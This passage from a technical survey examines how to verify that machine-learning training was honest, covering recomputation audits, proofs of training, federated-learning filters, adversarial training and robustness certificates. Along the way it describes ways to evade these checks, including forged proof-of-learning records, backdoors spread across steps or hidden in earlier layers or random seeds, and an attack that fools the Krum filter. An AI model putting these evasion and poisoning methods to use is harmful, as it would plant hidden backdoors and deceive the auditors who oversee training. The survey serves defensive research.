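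The method doesn't show that the trainer multiplied the right matrices. The trainer has to hand over the inputs and result of every product, and the verifier still has to recompute the other operations, which connect one product to the next. Those operations take far less computation than the products, but the trainer may have to transfer a lot of data.

### Repeating a sample of the steps

An auditor can also recompute a random selection of complete training steps, if the trainer saves the weights after every step and commits to them before the auditor chooses. As with the re-run rounds in the first section, if the trainer cheated in 10 per cent of the steps, an auditor who makes 44 independent checks has only about a 1 per cent chance of missing the cheating. This chance is the same whether the run has a thousand steps or a million.

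Rare cheating is much harder to catch. If only 1 per cent of the steps are false, the auditor needs 459 checks for the same confidence. If one step in 10,000 is false, 44 checks find it less than half a per cent of the time. One false step may be enough, because a trainer can use it to replace every weight in the model. The auditor can guard against this by always recomputing the steps in which the weights changed most, but the trainer can then spread a harmful change over several steps.

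Akgül and colleagues tested random checks in a simulation of federated learning with 200 clients. When the server verified 10 per cent of the clients' steps, it detected cheating within two rounds more than 99 per cent of the time. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of being checked, it takes about 44 false steps for the chance of detection to reach 99 per cent, so the result is weak evidence that the server would catch a client that cheats only once.

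Proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on recomputation too. The trainer keeps a record of the data, the settings and the weights at regular intervals. The auditor repeats parts of the run and accepts them if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones. Attackers have exploited this tolerance by taking a model obtained in some other way and constructing a false record leading up to it, in which each part that the auditor repeats ends within the permitted distance. Several of the original researchers published *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* in 2023.

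### Repeating only the last layers

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) also criticise proof-of-learning for missing small changes to the weights, which can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, checks each step as soon as the trainer finishes it. The auditor starts from the same weights and uses the batch that the trainer declared, but updates only the network's last layer or last few layers. If the result is too far from the trainer's weights for those layers, the auditor rejects the step.

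This works for a single step because the gradient for the last layers depends only on the batch and the starting weights, which are the same for both parties. After several steps, the trainer has updated the earlier layers and the auditor hasn't, so the comparison becomes less reliable. For one step, the auditor skips the gradients for most of the network, and it finished up to three times as fast as the trainer.

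Seddik and colleagues tested the method on four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trainer claimed to have used a clean batch but had poisoned some of its examples. For most models, checking only the last layer revealed the difference when 10 per cent of the batch was poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, detection required either 50 per cent of the batch to be poisoned or a few more layers to be checked. When the trainer secretly ran three more poisoned steps, the distance between the two sets of weights more than tripled.

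In all these tests, the trainer planted the backdoor by ordinary training, which changes every layer. An attacker who knew the method could try to change only the earlier layers, which the auditor never compares and would accept as the starting point for the next step. The method also requires the trainer and auditor to have identical hardware, doesn't work well with LoRA, and hasn't been tried on large models or in pretraining.

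### Settling disputes between trainers

Refereed recomputation needs at least two trainers that independently carry out the same run. If their final weights agree, the customer accepts them. If they differ, a referee compares hashes of the weights that the trainers saved halfway through. If the hashes match, the dispute lies in the second half of the run. If not, it lies in the first half. The referee keeps halving the disputed part in this way, and finds the first disputed step among 10,000 in about 14 comparisons. *Verde*, a 2025 protocol for machine learning, then searches within that step for the first operation on which the trainers disagree. The referee recomputes only this operation and rules against the trainer that got it wrong.

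The customer pays for two runs, which is far less than the price of a proof that costs a thousand times as much as the training. The method is reliable as long as at least one of the trainers is honest. If all of them collude, they can submit the same false weights, and there will be no dispute to settle. For this reason, as Xia and colleagues point out, the result doesn't let an outsider verify the model independently.

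### Why honest computers disagree

All these forms of recomputation compare two results, but two computers that both run the training correctly often get slightly different results because they round. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units, and different chips combine the partial results in different orders. The differences are usually tiny, but they carry over into every later step.

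An auditor who requires exact agreement will accuse honest trainers over rounding differences, but allowing a margin of error lets dishonest trainers make small changes. Attackers defeated proof-of-learning this way. Freivalds' test has the same problem, since an error smaller than the margin passes. In a refereed dispute, the search could stop at a harmless rounding difference that appeared long before the cheating.

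One solution is to make every chip carry out the operations in the same order, as Verde does, although this is somewhat slower. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed another in 2024. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than they need and then round, which removes most of the differences. The trainer also records which way it rounded the borderline cases, so the auditor can round them the same way.

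Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the disagreement by using whole numbers, which every computer adds the same way. Verifiable Fine-Tuning multiplies each value by 2¹⁴, or 16,384, and rounds it. The change of 0.04 in the earlier example becomes 655, which stands for 0.03998. The trainer must either train the model with these rounded numbers or prove that its weights lie within a stated margin of them. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that a wide margin weakens the guarantee and a narrow one makes the proof larger.

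*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) develops proofs in which both the prover and the verifier can round. The proofs use two limits on the error in the claimed result. An honest prover always succeeds if the error is below the lower limit, and any prover almost always fails if the error is above the upper limit. Neither outcome is guaranteed for errors between the two limits.

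Many proofs, including EIFFeL's, compare two polynomials at a random point, where different polynomials rarely have exactly the same value. With approximate arithmetic, the values only need to be close. The polynomial *x*¹⁰ is about 0.001 at *x* = 0.5, so it could pass for zero there. A dishonest prover can use such points to make its error a little smaller in every round of the proof. Das and colleagues prevent this partly by choosing points on the unit circle of the complex numbers, where *x*¹⁰ always has size 1. They also work backwards from the last check to set the permitted error for each stage, so that a large error at the start can't shrink enough to pass.

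The theorem covers calculations made up of additions and multiplications arranged in layers. The number of digits it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and a training run consists of thousands of steps with many layers each. The theorem may therefore help with single steps or finished models before it helps with whole runs.

### What open training runs check

Some projects train language models on computers that volunteers or strangers contribute over the internet, and they use much weaker checks than a proof of training. For INTELLECT-2, which the company Prime Intellect presented in 2025, outside machines generated answers to practice problems, and the project trained a model with 32 billion weights on them. The project checked fingerprints of the machines' intermediate results to confirm that they had run the right model. This check covers the answers but not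 the weight updates calculated from them. Xia and colleagues note that such fingerprints take little computation but give only statistical assurance.

In another run from 2025, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues let anyone send updates for a model with 1.2 billion weights. Their system, Gauntlet, estimated the loss with and without each update and used the difference to score the contributor, much like the tests that Fang and colleagues tried in 2019. This keeps out useless updates, but an update that carries a backdoor can still improve the model on ordinary text and earn a good score.

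*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptographic and blockchain technology in machine learning, observes that the industry has focused on showing that decentralised training of large models is feasible at all.

### Valid proofs of corrupted training

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the trainer followed the procedure on the committed data. If the data contain the 250 poisoned documents from the experiments by Souly and colleagues, an honest trainer will produce a backdoored model and a valid proof of its training. Alam and Saalmann say that secure computation can't protect against data poisoning. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that research on proofs of training generally assumes an authenticated dataset, and it excludes trainers who choose or forge their data.

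Allen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather report. Cryptography can show that a program fetched the report from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, a trainer can prove that a document came from a certain collection, but this proof helps only if the collection is sound.

A commitment to the data still has some value, because it prevents the trainer from swapping the dataset for a clean one before an investigation if someone later discovers a backdoor. Verifiable Fine-Tuning also labels each example with its source, licence and subject, and proves that no category exceeded its quota. This could stop one supplier from providing half of the training data, but 250 documents would fit within almost any quota. The quotas also rely on people to label the examples correctly.

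A run that passes every check can also be corrupted through its random numbers, which training uses to set the starting weights and choose the batches. In the second result by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer used the right algorithm on the right data and planted the backdoor through the random numbers alone. A proof that accepted the trainer's own random numbers would still be valid for the backdoored model.

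Alam and Saalmann's remedy is for an honest party to supply the randomness. The trainer should also commit to the data and the settings before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose data to suit them. Publishing the seed, the number from which a computer generates the random numbers, isn't enough, because the trainer could try thousands of seeds in private and publish the one that suits it best. Verifiable Fine-Tuning has a private mode that keeps the seed secret so that nobody can work out which examples the trainer used. In that mode, the proof would also have to show that the seed came from someone other than the trainer.

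## What happens when the defences are combined?

Filters, adversarial training and cryptographic proofs each leave gaps, which seems a good reason to combine them. Their benefits don't necessarily add up, because each defence changes the data, the updates or the model that the next one works with.

### Predicting side effects

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, surveyed how seven defences affect eight risks, including risks the defences weren't designed for. They conjecture that most side effects come from overfitting and memorisation. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training examples and on new ones. Memorisation is measured for a single example, as the difference between how often the model gets it right when trained with it and when trained without it. If those rates are 95 and 20 per cent,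 the memorisation score is 0.75.

The researchers list factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as dataset size, the number of rare examples and the number of weights in the model. To predict how a defence will affect a risk as a side effect, they look for a factor linked to both. They expect the defence to raise the risk if the two links are in the same direction and to lower it if they are in opposite directions.

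A membership inference attack works out whether a particular record was in the training data. It exploits differences in how a model behaves on training examples and on new ones. Adversarial training increases these differences, so it should make the attack easier, and experiments confirm this.

However, the prediction depends on which factor one picks. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors, and four of them suggest a lower risk. Duddu and colleagues predict the correct result by treating the difference in behaviour as dominant, since most attacks of this kind rely on it. That is reasonable, but a method that needs so much judgement is easier to fit to known results than to new cases. They did test two new predictions, and both held. One was that making a classifier fairer would make it harder to reconstruct its inputs from its answers, but only when the inputs had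 few attributes. With ten attributes, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while with twenty it was 0.93 whether or not the classifier had been made fairer.

Duddu and colleagues' framework helps little with poisoning. Adversarial training and poisoning share two factors, which suggest opposite effects. Outlier removal and poisoning share only one, the number of rare examples, and taken literally, it would imply that removing outliers makes poisoning worse. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that these factors are too few to settle either case, and that their framework shows correlations rather than causes.

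According to their survey of earlier experiments, outlier removal reduces poisoning and can also catch adversarial examples at test time, which are often outliers too. But it makes membership inference worse, because a model retrained without the outliers memorises other examples instead. Adversarial training also makes training data easier to reconstruct, because the model's gradients are easier to interpret. This could matter in federated learning, where clients send gradients to the server. If the same holds for those gradients, adversarial training strengthens the case for secure aggregation, which makes filtering harder.

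Both defences can also be unfair to rare groups. Outlier filters tend to discard examples from these groups, and adversarial training gives the least protection to classes with few examples. The survey covers each defence separately, so it doesn't show how much worse the unfairness becomes when they are combined.

### Adversarial training in federated learning

Federated systems have reason to combine filters with adversarial training, because filters address forged updates and adversarial training addresses inputs altered at test time. *SAFE* (2026) describes the usual procedure in a system for brain–computer interfaces. Each client alters its own examples to raise the loss, trains on them and sends its model to the server, which combines the models. SAFE searches for these alterations in a single step to save computation on the clients, although single-step training can make a model look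 more robust than it is.

Adversarial training may make outlier removal harder. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) argues that adversarial training's search for harmful alterations magnifies the differences between clients' data, and reports that clients' models drifted further apart as the alterations became stronger. These differences make Byzantine updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. *ProDiGy* (2025) proposes a filter designed to handle such differences.

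The seven-client example shows how this could help an attacker. Suppose adversarial training doubles the spread of the honest values, so they become 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. If both Byzantine clients send 0.6, the median is 0.8, an error of 0.2 instead of 0.1. Doubling the spread also quadruples G². By the theorem of Allouah and colleagues, this quadruples the part of a whole run's error bound that more training can't reduce.

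A server can try to reduce the spread before filtering. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing filters, supports this with nearest neighbour mixing, the averaging step described earlier.

### Zizzo's experiments with three filters

In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) ran what they believed was the first study of adversarial training in federated learning. They split each dataset equally among 51 clients, all of which took part in every round. Half of the examples in each batch were adversarial. The resulting models were nearly as robust as centrally trained ones on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On clothing images, accuracy under attack fell from 80 per cent with central training to 69 per cent with federated training.

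Training was much less stable in a more realistic test with 3,500 users. It failed to converge when half or all of the examples were adversarial from the start. It converged when 10 per cent of the examples were adversarial for the first 200 rounds and 80 per cent for the next 2,300. The model then got 34 per cent of altered images right, compared with none after ordinary training, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83 to 72 per cent.

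Zizzo and colleagues then added filters and malicious clients to the 51-client system. They tested the trimmed mean and Bulyan against the 2019 attack by Baruch and colleagues, and Krum against a new attack. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with an attack. "Robust accuracy" is accuracy on test images altered to mislead the model.

| Dataset and filter | Malicious clients | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
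|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 24 | 99.0 → 94.0 | 92.8 → 46.2 |
| MNIST, Bulyan | 12 | 99.1 → 96.6 | 92.7 → 79.0 |
| MNIST, Krum | 24 | 97.4 → 88.4 | 81.8 → 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 24 | 85.1 → 70.0 | 69.1 → 50.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Bulyan | 12 | 88.9 → 78.1 | 70.0 → 60.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Krum | 24 | 85.5 → 77.3 | 70.0 → 4.2 |

When nobody attacked, the trimmed mean and Bulyan reduced robustness little or not at all. Under attack, robustness fell more than ordinary accuracy in most cases. With the trimmed mean on MNIST, ordinary accuracy fell by 5 percentage points and robust accuracy by almost 47, so an operator who measured only ordinary accuracy would have missed most of the damage. Robust accuracy under attack peaked at 46.2 per cent and then fell quickly.

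The attack on Krum made the model appear robust. The malicious client trained part of the model with its output scores divided by 100. When the division is removed, the scores become so large that the model is almost completely certain of its answers. The gradient nearly vanishes, so a standard search for harmful alterations has almost no gradient to follow. The client changed only the layer with the fewest weights, which kept its update close enough to the others for Krum to select it.

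In a standard test on MNIST, this model's robust accuracy was 82 per cent. It fell to 0.3 per cent when the researchers rescaled the scores before computing the gradient, and to 13 per cent when they used alterations computed on a different model. The attack didn't work against the trimmed mean or Bulyan, because averaging values near the median removes the fine control it needs.

Bulyan did best, but it was tested against only 12 malicious clients, the most it is designed for, while the others were tested against 24. Bulyan also uses Krum's pairwise distances, which are hard to calculate when secure aggregation hides the updates. Zizzo and colleagues didn't run the same attacks against ordinary training or measure how far apart the honest updates were, so although their results show that filters can fail to protect adversarial training, they don't show that adversarial training makes filters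 weaker.

Later evidence is limited. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (2022) cites a study by Lee in which filters substantially reduced robustness. *Lorica* (2025) notes that most federated adversarial training methods assume honest clients, and includes malicious ones in its own threat model. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) still treats filters and adversarial training as solutions to separate problems, and describes an efficient defence against altered inputs on the client side as an open challenge.

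### SecureLearn, a filter followed by adversarial training

The case for combining outlier removal with adversarial training is stronger when a developer holds all the data. Tao and colleagues' theorem guarantees that adversarial training limits the damage from poisoning only if the labels are correct and the alterations are small. A filter that removes mislabelled and distant examples brings the dataset closer to these conditions, and adversarial training can then counter small alterations that the filter missed. The filter must still catch triggers larger than the theorem allows, because adversarial training may strengthen those backdoors.

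The doctoral thesis *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2025) combines two of these defences in a system called SecureLearn, which first cleans the training data and then applies a form of adversarial training based on the data's features. SecureLearn is meant to work for neural networks and for older types of model, which are less suited to ordinary adversarial training because they don't learn by following gradients.

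Paracha tested decision trees, which classify by a series of simple questions; random forests, which combine the answers of many trees; Gaussian naive Bayes, which treats each feature as independent and normally distributed; and neural networks. The first of three attacks changed labels at random, and the second poisoned a particular subgroup of the data. The third, which Paracha had developed earlier in the thesis, used outliers to distort the boundaries between classes.

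With the defences combined, results varied by model. Recall is the share of a class's members that the model finds, and the F1 score combines recall with the share of the model's positive answers that are correct. Neural networks kept both at 97 per cent or more. With 20 per cent of the data poisoned by the outlier attack, random forests kept a recall of at least 84 per cent and an F1 score of at least 82 per cent. Naive Bayes did much worse on MNIST, with a minimum recall of 57 per cent and a minimum F1 score of 56 per cent. This contradicts the abstract, which says both measures stayed above 75 per cent for all models. The abstract also gives decision trees a minimum recall of 78.2 per cent but an F1 score of 7.8, which is probably a misprint. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent.

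These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show whether the two stages work better together than the stronger one alone. The abstract calls SecureLearn "attack-agnostic" but mentions no attack adapted to it. An attacker who knew about both stages could look for poison that passes the filter and still exceeds the limit used in adversarial training.

### Proving that a hidden model is robust

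A customer might want evidence that a defence worked, while the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system for this situation. PANDA proves local robustness, meaning that no alteration of a given input within a limit ε changes the model's answer.

The linear classifier from the section on adversarial training gives the input (0.4, 0.2) a score of 0.2. If each input value can change by at most 0.03, the score can fall by at most 0.15, so it stays positive and the answer is still "yes". A neural network is harder to analyse because it has bent or curved functions between its layers. PANDA uses an existing algorithm, CROWN, which encloses each of these functions between two straight lines.

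ReLU, a common function of this kind, replaces negative numbers with 0. If its input *z* must lie between −1 and 3, the upper line can be 0.75 × (*z* + 1), which equals 0 at −1 and 3 at 3, and the lower line can be *z* itself. CROWN combines such lines through all the layers to calculate how far another class's score could rise above that of the predicted class. If no other class's score can rise above it, the model is robust at that input.

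The developer runs CROWN first, commits to the weights and the intermediate results, and then proves that each step is correct. The proof only needs to show that the chosen lines are valid, so it doesn't have to repeat the search for them. For an S-shaped function, it is enough to check each line at four points. The gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or where the two have the same slope, and an S-shaped curve has any given slope in at most two places.

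Zhong and colleagues report an average proving time of 102 seconds on one processor core for a three-layer MNIST network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Verification took 4.6 seconds and the proof was 9 megabytes. CROWN alone took about 0.2 seconds on the same network, so hiding the weights made the calculation several hundred times slower. For the largest networks, with 2.9 million weights, proving took between 172 and 334 seconds. Each proof covers only one input, so at 102 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 test images would take about 12 days on one core.

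The guarantee has some gaps. PANDA uses rounded numbers, and Zhong and colleagues haven't proved that rounding never produces a false certificate, though their tests found only small differences. The code they tested also omits the parts that keep the weights secret, which they expect would increase proving time by a small constant factor. They warn that a developer could publish certificates only for favourable inputs.

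Such a certificate could still expose the attack on Krum. CROWN's bounds hold for every alteration within ε, including those a gradient search can't find, so apart from rounding errors it can't certify an input if one of these alterations would make the model misclassify it. In ordinary federated learning, the clients already have the shared model, so they could run CROWN themselves without a zero-knowledge proof.

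### Proving that a defence was applied

A robustness certificate describes the finished model, however the developer trained it. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, CROWN certified 97 images for an adversarially trained three-layer network and 98 for an ordinary one, so a reader can't tell from the certificates alone which network had adversarial training. Nor can a reader tell whether the developer filtered the data, because a network trained on unfiltered data could have the same certificates and contain a backdoor whose trigger exceeds ε.

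To prove that they used a filter, such as one that removes examples far from the centre of their class, a developer would have to:

1. commit to the complete dataset before filtering it;
2. prove that the centres and distances are correct;
3. prove that the filter kept every example within the declared distance and no others;
4. prove that the model results from training on exactly those examples.

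The second and third steps need only simple arithmetic for each example. The fourth is a complete proof of training, with the overhead described in the previous section. Without it, the developer could filter one dataset and train on another. Spectral signatures would require two such proofs, because the method trains two networks.

Proofs about a procedure are easier when the procedure is simple. Zhong and colleagues mention Confidential-PROFITT, a 2023 system for proving that a decision tree's training obeyed constraints on how the tree splits the data. Lesaignoux and colleagues showed that a server can prove it filtered clients' updates without proving how the clients calculated them.

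Proving adversarial training would take much longer than proving ordinary training. If the proving time grew in proportion to the computing needed for a ten-step search, Kaizen's 14.7 minutes per training step would become about 2.7 hours. The proof would still show only that the developer followed the procedure, which can fail to produce a robust model. For small alterations, a proof about the finished model therefore takes less computing and is more informative. But when the trigger is unknown, the developer doesn't know what limit to certify. Proving that a filter ran is more relevant in that case, although a filter that ran as declared may still have missed the poisoned data.
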